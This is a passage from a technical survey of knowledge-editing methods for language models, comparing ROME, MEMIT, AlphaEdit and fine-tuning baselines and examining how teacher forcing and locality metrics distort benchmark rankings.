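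Almost all the harmful edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models cannot attend to any other token, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject removes this difference, so the averaged and unaveraged keys no longer match. Llama 2 largely avoids the problem because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every input. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the same kind of edit made Llama 2 collapse too.

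*Rebuilding ROME* calls the corrected editor R-ROME and tests it on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made separately and then in sequence.

| Editor | Edits | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | Separate | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 |
| R-ROME | Separate | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 |
| Original ROME | In sequence | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 |
| R-ROME | In sequence | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 |

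The fault rarely causes harmful edits, so it hardly affected success on separate edits, but one harmful edit in a long sequence is enough to ruin the model. Sequential-editing comparisons that used the original code therefore understate what ROME's method can do. R-ROME still lost 21 points of locality between separate and sequential edits. Its weight changes kept growing and its scores on language tasks kept falling, so correcting the keys doesn't stop the gradual damage.

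The correction also does not make the troublesome edits succeed. Yang and colleagues found that the corrected method's edit success on those cases was only 5% on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J, because the test prompts still began with the subject. Placing one of the random texts before the test prompts raised both figures to 100%, but generalization stayed at 17% and 33%.

### AlphaEdit: directions that preserved keys do not use

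MEMIT trades new values against old ones, so a large enough batch of edits can outweigh preservation. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this trade-off with a restriction on where the edit can go. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to preserve. If the weight change satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

and every preserved key returns exactly its old value. Such a change responds only to the null space of the preserved keys, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them.

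To find these directions, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that no preserved key uses. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these eigenvectors, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the unused directions and removes the rest. AlphaEdit then minimizes

$$\|\Delta P K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

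The first term stores the new values and the second limits the size of the change. The columns of $K_p$ are the keys of earlier edits, so the third term protects those edits. Writing $M = \Delta P$ for the projected change and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$M = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Suppose that the preserved keys all lie along (1, 0) and the edited key is (1, 1). The unused direction is (0, 1), so

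$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Leaving out the penalty on size, the edit is $M = r\,(0,\ 1)$. It has these effects, compared with the plain rank-one change:

| Key | Plain rank-one change | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | $r$ | $r$ |
| (1, 0), the preserved keys | $0.5r$ | 0 |
| (0, 1), a key outside the preserved set | $0.5r$ | $r$ |

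The penalty on size halves the change in this example, to $r\,(0,\ 0.5)$, but the preserved keys still don't move.

MEMIT would find the same edit here, $r\,(0,\ 1)$, because it makes both terms of MEMIT's objective zero. When the preserved keys have no component in some direction, MEMIT already uses that direction for the edit. MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ when the preserved keys have at least a small component in every direction.

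### When preserved keys fill the whole space

The preserved keys usually leave no direction unused. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so 6,400 independent preserved keys are enough to span every direction, and AlphaEdit estimates $K_0K_0^\top$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Gupta and colleagues note that with so many keys, this matrix is always invertible in practice, so none of its eigenvalues is exactly zero. Strictly applied, the projection would then be $P = 0$, and AlphaEdit could not change anything.

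Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. This makes the guarantee approximate. If $\tau$ is the threshold, the total disturbance to the preserved values satisfies

$$\|\Delta P K_0\|^2 \le \tau\,\|\Delta P\|^2$$

The disturbance is small as long as the weight change is small, but it can build up over many edits. Raising the threshold lets edits change the weights in more directions, but it protects the old values less. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 9 and 1, AlphaEdit could not make any edit unless the threshold were at least 1, and then the output for a preserved key along (0, 1) would change by as much as the output for the edited key.

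MEMIT penalizes the use of each direction in proportion to how much ordinary keys use it. AlphaEdit blocks directions whose eigenvalues are above the threshold and applies the same small penalty to all the others. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 0.005, with the edited key still at (1, 1). With $\lambda = 15{,}000$, MEMIT's penalty on the second direction is $15{,}000 \times 0.005 = 75$, and the edit moves the value only about 1% of the way to its target. AlphaEdit's penalty on that direction is 1, and its edit moves the value halfway. Real keys are longer, so an edit can be spread over far more directions, but the example shows how AlphaEdit can protect common directions strictly and still store new values.

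### What the projection changes in practice

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, in batches of 100. They ran AlphaEdit with MEMIT's settings for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, including which layers to edit.

| Model | Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
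| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |

AlphaEdit improved locality by 6 to 16 points over MEMIT. Its gain in edit success varied widely by model, from about one point on GPT-J to 33 on Llama 3, where MEMIT had largely failed. On ZsRE, the gain in edit success on Llama 3 was 60 points. Llama 3 also kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while the older editors brought them close to zero by about 2,000. AlphaEdit's projection added less than a second to the nearly four minutes MEMIT needed for each batch of 100 edits.

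Some of AlphaEdit's lead may come from its protection of earlier edits rather than from the projection. The original MEMIT formula has no term for the keys of earlier edits, and Fang's team ran the older editors from their original code. On GPT-J, MEMIT's locality was 73.7% after 10,000 edits in one batch, where the formula includes all their keys, but only 63.64% after 2,000 edits in a sequence of batches. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the missing term matters.

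Fang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding only the projection to MEMIT and two of its variants, PRUNE and RECT, which limit the weight change in other ways. On average, the three methods' editing scores rose by 28% and their scores on general tasks by 43%. The projection evidently helps on its own, without changing where the edits go.

Another ablation varied how much text AlphaEdit used to estimate the preserved keys. With a tenth of the usual data, locality on Llama 3 fell from 67.88% to 56.12%, while edit success fell only from 98.90% to 95.21%. A small sample misses some directions that other facts use, so AlphaEdit allows edits along them. The result supports the explanation that the preserved keys protect locality.

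Even with all the data, AlphaEdit lost between 8 and 22 points of locality compared with the unedited models. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a neighbor of the edited subject may share the rare directions that AlphaEdit uses. The guarantee also can't cover the edited subject's other properties, because they share the edited key. On WikiData-recent, which tests those properties, locality was 54.76% for AlphaEdit and 41.02% for MEMIT. Portability also remained poor. On multi-step questions from MQuAKE, a dataset about the consequences of edits, GPT-J scored 5.03% after AlphaEdit and 3.35% after MEMIT.

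### Newer models and longer sequences

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the 2,000-edit experiment on the original three models. Their CounterFact scores for edit success, generalization and locality were within about a point of the published ones. AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where edit success was 99.80% and locality fell from 84.01% before editing to 79.97%.

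AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 2B, with 45.25% edit success on CounterFact and 0.43% on ZsRE. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the cause is a normalization step that Gemma 2 applies after the MLP layer, which rescales the change the edit makes. They did not test this by removing the step or adapting the editor to it. AlphaEdit also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence against the method, because the unedited model already scored close to chance on CounterFact and only 2.15% on ZsRE.

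Suresh and Hariharan then extended the sequence to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, edit success on all four models was between 48% and 50%, about what guessing would give. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.83%, and Llama 3 8B had partly recovered to 69.35%. They suggest that AlphaEdit may have used up the available directions by 5,000 edits, but that can't easily explain a recovery. GPT-J's scores on general tasks also declined only gradually over the same range, so a faulty run or measurement at 5,000 edits seems more likely for that model. They leave open whether its recovery was real.

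The evidence of damage to Llama 3 8B is stronger because scores fell on several benchmarks. The model's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The preserved keys come from the original model, so the projection may protect less as the model changes.

The quality of the edited models' writing is also uncertain. Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent text from them and found a possible fault in the text-generation code. Replacing that code appeared to fix the output of the unedited models but not that of the edited ones. They could not tell whether the software or the edits caused the remaining problem.

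AlphaEdit's projection is also limited in a more basic way, because it controls which keys trigger a change but not the direction in which their values move. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that this direction matters. A model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a small push in one of these weak directions can exceed the normal variation there. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the largest relative changes in layer 30 were in the weakest directions. This does not prove that the changes are harmful, since Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning. In their broader tests, though, a simple retrieval baseline, which looks up new facts in an outside store, outperformed every editor that changed the model's weights.

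## How the scoring changes the ranking

Many published edit success scores come from tests in which the evaluator gives the model part of the correct answer. When researchers let edited models write their own answers, most scores fall sharply, and some of the top-ranked editing methods drop to the bottom. Common measures of locality also have faults that can change the ranking.

### Teacher forcing

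Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each of the three names is one token. With teacher forcing, the evaluator appends the whole correct answer to the question, runs the model once, and checks whether its most probable next token matches the answer at each position.

| Text before the prediction | Model's top prediction | Correct token |
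|---|---|---|
| The question | Marie | Wilhelm |
| The question + "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad |
| The question + "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen |

The model scores two out of three, or 67%. On its own, it would have written "Marie" and probably continued with "Curie". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the second token, so the first mistake does not affect later predictions. The two correct predictions may not come from the edit, since "Röntgen" is a likely word after "Wilhelm Conrad" in any text.

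In ordinary use, a model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model gets each of three tokens right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are right, and its errors are independent, its average score under teacher forcing is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

Teacher forcing inflates a score only by giving credit for partly correct answers. If the top prediction is right at every position, a model that always picks its top prediction will write the same answer without being given the correct earlier tokens. Single-token answers are unaffected because they can't be partly correct.

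The practice is still common. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses it through EasyEdit, counting the fraction of tokens that match. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses the model's own generation as a core measure.

### QAEdit: letting the model answer

*The Mirage of Model Editing* introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 edits built from three ordinary question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which editors such as ROME need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question. The researchers edited Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting from the original model for each edit. They used only questions that each model had answered wrongly, which left more than 10,000 per model.

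The six editors were FT-M, MEND, MEMIT, ROME with its corrected code, GRACE and WISE. The last two leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE looks up replacement values for a layer's output in a table of stored edits. WISE stores edits in a side memory, and a router controls when that memory is used.

The researchers scored every edit in two ways. The conventional test gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, checks only as many tokens as the correct answer has, and allows partial credit. The realistic test adds an instruction to answer the question and lets the model generate text until it stops naturally. GPT-4o mini then judges the whole response. The table shows edit success on QAEdit in percent.

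| Editor | Llama 2: conventional | Llama 2: realistic | Mistral: conventional | Mistral: realistic | Llama 3: conventional | Llama 3: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.3 | 54.4 | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 84.5 | 55.5 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 85.0 | 56.3 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 99.1 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1.8 |
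| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 97.9 | 2.4 | 91.0 | 12.1 |

Average edit success fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. Harder questions explain little of this drop, because the average also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. On Llama 2, GRACE and WISE fell from above ROME to the last two places.

### What causes the fall

The researchers also changed the parts of the test separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged in rows, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

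| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Let the model generate the answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace partial credit with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

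Adding a short instruction to the prompt cut GRACE's score by more than half, and most of what remained was partial credit. The other four editors lost the most in the last row, where the evaluator no longer truncated the response to the length of the correct answer. ROME overtook FT-M once the model had to generate its own answer.

With the bare question, FT-M still scored 100% without teacher forcing. But when the model's own output also determined where the answer ended, FT-M's score fell to 20.2%, compared with 47.8% for ROME. FT-M trains the model to produce the tokens of the answer, and its objective, as usually written, doesn't train the model to stop after them.

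Some of these late failures are questionable. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly, and the judge's instructions treat a repeated answer as wrong. Another gave the target answer, Mary Kom, and then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. The edit changed the fact in both cases. A third model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", which is a real error.

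*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) agrees that teacher forcing inflates scores but criticizes this use of a judge, because most target answers have fewer than five tokens while the judge may have to read up to 512. Ren and colleagues limited responses from instruction-tuned models to 50 tokens and checked their scoring against human judgments of a sample. If the question is only whether the fact changed, the best estimate probably lies between the last two rows of the table.

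### A thousand edits in sequence

The researchers then made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. Under the realistic test, average edit success was 9.3%. FT-M kept 53.1% of its edits on Llama 2, 45.4% on Mistral and 22.9% on Llama 3. The next best result was 19.5%, for WISE on Llama 2. ROME, MEMIT and MEND were at or near zero, and scored little better even under the conventional test.

FT-M kept its edits but changed most of the model's unrelated answers. Its locality was 7.2% on Llama 2, 20.4% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE had perfect locality, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded, so it left the model almost unchanged.

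Batch size mattered a great deal. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, and FT-M when it made them one at a time, but neither reached 30% on Llama 3. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20, MEMIT's first batch of edits worked well at first, but much less well after later batches were added. This matches the interference described earlier. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit, which address that problem directly, so their results on long sequences of edits still need to be tested this way.

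### Rules that favor one editor

CounterFact's lenient rule for success can also affect how methods rank. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) applied three scoring rules to the same edits. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and with two methods that put edited facts in the prompt, one inserting all of them and the other retrieving the four most relevant. The table shows accuracy on CounterFact's test prompts for GPT-J, with 16 edits per batch.

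| Rule | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more probable than the alternative | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Right token on top at each position | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| Right answer appears in generated text | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |

MEMIT ranked first under the scoring rule its designers used, last under the second rule, and third under the final rule. Most other rankings in the study did not change. Searching generated text for the answer can also give undeserved credit, because a match can be accidental. When asked where Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model named the Italian Parliament but received credit for "Rome" because it then gave Rome as his birthplace.

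All these rules use prompts where the new answer is right. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added prompts where it is wrong. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Nine recent editors failed this kind of test on four datasets, and all did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. The negation result is unsurprising for locate-then-edit methods, because the model computes the edited key at the end of the name, before it reads "is not". Since every editor failed, the test is more useful for interpreting a high edit success score than for choosing the best editor.

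### Editing facts the model got wrong

An editing method also gets too much credit if the model already knew the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that an unedited Llama 2 7B scored 47.40% on WikiData-recent and 37.49% on ZsRE. FT-L raised the WikiData-recent score only to 56.30%, so most of its apparent success was there before editing. Some of the unedited model's score may come from partial credit under teacher forcing rather than from knowledge.

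Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from questions that each model answered wrongly before editing, so every model starts with an edit success of zero. They turned Wikidata facts into questions, collected more than 12,000 wrong answers from each of three models, and sampled about 2,000 per model across 26 topics. Across the three models, the methods generally ranked, from worst to best, FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE and GRACE. FT-M, which had scored 100% on WikiData-recent, reached only about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral.

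GRACE ranks first here but last on QAEdit, probably because the prompts differ. HalluEditBench measures edit success with the same question it used to find the error, and GRACE works well when the question stays the same. GRACE scored lower than the unedited model on rewordings and other forms of the question.

HalluEditBench tests locality with questions about the edited subject's other properties. After an edit to OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, the question might be who its chief executive is. FT-M had the best locality on both Llama 2 and Mistral, where it reached about 80%. ROME stayed below 40% on Mistral and Llama 3. The order of the other editors varied widely between models, with LoRA second best on Llama 2 but second worst on Mistral.

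The ranking changed again on two other tests. On questions that required two to six reasoning steps, most editors made the model less accurate, and ICE improved it only slightly. When Huang's team repeatedly told the edited models that their answer was wrong, ROME and MEMIT edits mostly persisted on Llama 3 and Mistral, while ICE and GRACE edits did not.

### What locality scores miss

Locality scores on ZsRE and CounterFact often rely on an answer stored in the dataset. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies several problems with this.

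The stored answer may not be the one the model gave before the edit. On 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the stored answer only 33% of the time. Even on those questions, its response matched the stored text exactly only 0.5% of the time, because a model can write "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" or answer in a sentence.

Teacher forcing avoids that strictness but gives credit for fluency. Once the model is given "Massachusetts", "Institute" is a likely next word whatever the question was. Llama 3 scored 40.6% on the questions where its own answer matched the stored one and 37.6% where it didn't, so the score hardly depends on whether the model has learned the fact.

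CounterFact's rule is too easy to pass because the score doesn't change if a third answer becomes more likely than both the old object and the new one.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. For a question $q$, they take the probabilities of the next token before and after the edit and compute the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta_e}(q)\big)$$

They also compute a score that is easier to read, the share of the $k$ most probable tokens that stay in the top $k$:

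$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta_e)|}{k}$$

Suppose the top five words for the surface of *The Thinker* are bronze, marble, stone, metal and plaster before the edit, and bronze, limestone, stone, marble and granite afterward. Three of the five remain, so the overlap is 60%. Under CounterFact's rule, this would count as no change because bronze is still more probable than limestone.

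Liu and colleagues checked that the new scores respond to damage by varying $\lambda$, MEMIT's weight on preserving old values, from 150 to 1.5 million. At each setting, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. The conventional score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the overlap for the single top token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. On ZsRE, the conventional score was higher after editing than before, which makes little sense for a measure of damage.

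They then compared ten editors. The table shows five of them on Llama 3 8B Instruct, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

| Editor | CounterFact: conventional | CounterFact: top-token overlap | ZsRE: conventional | ZsRE: top-token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
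| EMMET | 87.3 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

On ZsRE, the conventional score ranks PMET first and MEMIT third among these editors, while the overlap ranks MEMIT first and PMET fourth. RLEdit looks almost harmless by the conventional score, although the model's top token changed on more than 98% of the questions. RLEdit was designed for sequences of edits, so a single large batch may not suit it.

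AlphaEdit and MEMIT score nearly the same on CounterFact by the conventional measure, but AlphaEdit changes the model's predictions more. Its KL divergence is also higher than MEMIT's on both datasets with GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B. AlphaEdit's earlier lead in locality came from edits made in sequence. Here MEMIT's formula includes the keys of all the edits at once, and the lead disappears even under the conventional measure.

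Liu and colleagues also found that the new scores ranked editors more consistently across the two datasets. They measured consistency with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On Llama 3, $\tau$ averaged 0.82 for the new scores and 0.10 for the old. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because one of the old scores follows a different rule on each dataset.

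The replacement is also limited because it covers only the first token after the question. It can miss later errors and count harmless changes in style as damage. After thousands of edits with short answers, a model might start with the answer itself instead of "The". That would lower the overlap without any loss of knowledge, and may explain part of the large drop on ZsRE.

### When a general benchmark looks unchanged

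Some researchers have used MMLU to check locality. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* compares MMLU with a purpose-built locality test on free-text edits. For each edit, the purpose-built test includes a Wikipedia passage on a related topic, a random passage and a short question about an unrelated fact. It scores how similar in meaning the edited model's output is to the original model's, so an unedited model scores 100.

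On one of the two datasets, MMLU accuracy for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by at most 1.17 points after editing, from 64.06% to 62.89%. On the purpose-built test, even the best editing method lost 16.56 points. These drops can't be compared directly, because the tests use different scales and a harmless rewording lowers the purpose-built test's similarity score but not multiple-choice accuracy.

The ranking of the editors is better evidence that MMLU can mislead. On this dataset, MMLU and the similarity score ranked the editors similarly. On the other dataset, AnyEdit, an editor designed for free text, had the lowest MMLU score of seven editors but the highest similarity score. The fine-tuning method had the highest MMLU score and the second-lowest similarity score. So an MMLU score that barely changes after an edit is weak evidence that the edit left related answers unchanged.

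### Which rankings survive

*The Mirage of Model Editing* tests FT-M and ROME on three models and three datasets, which gives nine comparisons of edit success. FT-M wins all nine under the conventional test, but under the realistic test ROME wins five and FT-M four. ROME's clearest advantage in the realistic test is on ZsRE, where it leads on every model by 11 to 18 points.

MEND beat ROME in four of six conventional comparisons but only one of six realistic ones. The high scores of GRACE and WISE depend on test conditions that users can't reproduce, such as repeating the edit's exact prompt or knowing the answer's length in advance.

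ROME and MEMIT still perform similarly on single edits under the realistic test. They differ by less than 10 points in all nine comparisons, and neither consistently scores higher, as expected of two editors with nearly the same formula.

For locality, the choice of questions matters more than the way the model produces its answers. On CounterFact's questions about neighboring subjects, ROME's realistic locality was 93.9% on Llama 2 and 84.5% on Llama 3, compared with 59.2% and 13.8% for FT-M. ROME also led under conventional scoring. FT-M does better than ROME on both KnowEdit and HalluEditBench when the questions concern the edited subject's other properties. Each editor's advantage appears in more than one study, so which one has better locality depends on the answers a user wants to protect.

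## Fine-tuning with the baseline repaired

Fine-tuning is known as a weak editing method mostly because of versions that used a poor objective or trained on one edit at a time. With those faults corrected, it makes almost every edit, even with 100,000 edits, and the model keeps its general capability in most tests. But the best-known corrected version has poor locality, which its original evaluation did not measure.

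### How fine-tuning became the weak baseline

In 2020, fine-tuning was the recommended method. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) trained early language models such as BERT on all the changed facts together and limited how far each weight could move. One edit changed the location of the Della Pia Glacier from Antarctica to Asia. Each fact could come with several training questions, and the test question was worded differently. Without the limit, the models learned the new facts but got almost all the others wrong. Zhu and colleagues found fine-tuning with the limit simple and effective, especially when they trained only the model's first or last block. Mixing unchanged facts into the training batches did not prevent forgetting on its own, but could help when combined with the limit.

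Later researchers used fine-tuning under less favorable conditions. De Cao and colleagues found that training one layer worked well on the exact wording of a fact-checking claim but often failed on rewordings. In the baseline that became FT-L, Meng and colleagues kept the limit on weight changes but trained on one edit at a time.

FT-L's objective also hurts its performance, because it trains the model to predict every token of the answer from a single position. The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If an answer has four different tokens, even perfect training gives the correct first token a probability of only 25%.

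### Adding paraphrases and unrelated facts

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) made an early challenge to this baseline in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits at once and computed the loss only on the answer, as FT-M does. For each edit, they added 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front and 20 unrelated facts that should stay the same. The table shows the effect of each step, with MEMIT for comparison.

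| Training | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Add prefixed prompts | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| Add unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| Same data, training only layers 3–5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Most of the gain in generalization came from the prefixed prompts, and most of the gain in locality came from the unrelated facts. In the last fine-tuning row, Gangadhar and Stratos trained three of the layers that MEMIT edits, and the result beat MEMIT on generalization and locality. The other fine-tuning rows used LoRA, so the last row differs from them in training method as well as choice of layers.

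The unrelated facts came from CounterFact's own training data. Gangadhar and Stratos removed any facts that appeared in the test, but they still trained the model on the kind of prompt that the locality test uses. MEND has a similar advantage, while MEMIT relies on general Wikipedia text.

The edited model also wrote badly. Its fluency score fell from 622.4 to 352.0. It recovered to 609.2 only when the researchers added ordinary Wikipedia text to the training, and this change slightly lowered the overall editing score. On single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME remained ahead. Gangadhar and Stratos did not try to preserve general capability.

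### Training on all the edits together

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, identified another fault. Editing software usually trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves on without returning to it, which the researchers call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It passes over the whole dataset repeatedly, taking a small step on each example each time.

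The overlapping keys from the discussion of MEND show why this matters. The keys are $k_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8,\ 0.6)$, and the edits should move their values by $r$ and $-r$. Training the first edit to completion gives the weight change $r k_1^\top$, which also moves the second value by $0.8r$. The second edit then has to move its value by $-1.8r$ to reach the target. This moves the first value by $-1.8r \times 0.8 = -1.44r$, so its net change is $-0.44r$ instead of $r$.

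If training returns to both edits, the error in the first value falls from $1.44r$ to $0.92r$ after the second pass, and to less than $0.03r$ after ten. The weight change gradually approaches $r\,(1,\ -3)$, the solution that MALMEN's least-squares formula, without its penalty, calculates directly. Real fine-tuning takes smaller steps through a more complicated network than this example, but it can also correct interference between edits over repeated passes.

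Yang and colleagues tested this by changing only the order of training. The table shows the results of 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, one example per update. The unedited model's capability score was 57.26.

| Editor | Edit success: depth-first | Edit success: breadth-first | Generalization: depth-first | Generalization: breadth-first | Capability: depth-first | Capability: breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
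| FT-M | 75.30 | 99.70 | 67.20 | 91.80 | 28.30 | 39.30 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.80 | 90.50 | 3.30 | 69.70 | 44.81 | 49.89 |
| FT-L | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 14.96 | 23.47 |

FT-M's edit success also rose to nearly 100% on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, from 41.10% and 58.70%.

Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 edits into five groups and compared their success rates. After depth-first training with FT-M, edit success rose steadily from 51% for the first group to 96% for the last. After five breadth-first passes, it was at least 97% for every group. The model had learned the early edits in both cases, but later edits overwrote many of them in depth-first training.

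They also added a marker to the end of every answer, which teaches the model to stop. FT-M's usual objective lacks this marker, which lowered the method's scores on QAEdit.

The marker may also explain why FT-L failed on CounterFact, where its edit success on Llama 3 was zero with either order of training. Only 1.3% of the CounterFact answers in *KLOD*'s sample had more than one token, so FT-L's flaw should rarely matter there. But the marker gives every answer at least two tokens, and FT-L trains the model to produce them all at the same position. The model may therefore end its answer before writing anything.

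### Larger batches

With breadth-first training and one example per update, models edited with FT-M still scored about 18 points below the unedited model on capability. When Yang and colleagues averaged the gradient over larger batches, FT-M's capability score rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's. Generalization fell slightly for FT-M and more for AdaLoRA.

They attribute the improvement to more stable gradients. The gradient from a single edit includes whatever is peculiar to that edit, and averaging over a batch cancels much of this. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. One pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 updates with one example each, but ten with batches of 100. Adam's steps are roughly the same size however large the gradient is, so taking fewer of them may leave the weights closer to where they started. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

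### A sweep of 160 locations

Most fine-tuning baselines train the layer that a locate-then-edit method uses. Yang and colleagues tried every layer of three models. In each layer, they tested five choices of what to train: the entire layer, all of attention, the whole MLP, the MLP's first matrix, or its second matrix. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it had 160 locations. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits at each location.

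Fine-tuning at almost every location, including the attention modules, achieved near-perfect edit success. Training the second MLP matrix was the most reliable, while training larger parts occasionally failed at particular layers.

The choice of location mattered more for the other two measures. Generalization was highest in early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a larger part of the layer also improved it. Capability peaked in similar places, but the later peak was stronger, and training a single MLP matrix preserved capability best. A good location for generalization is therefore not always good for capability.

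Yang and colleagues prioritized capability because they expected that they could improve generalization by adding training examples. They did not consider locality in choosing where to edit. They chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama 3 and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. They named the resulting editor LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with breadth-first training.

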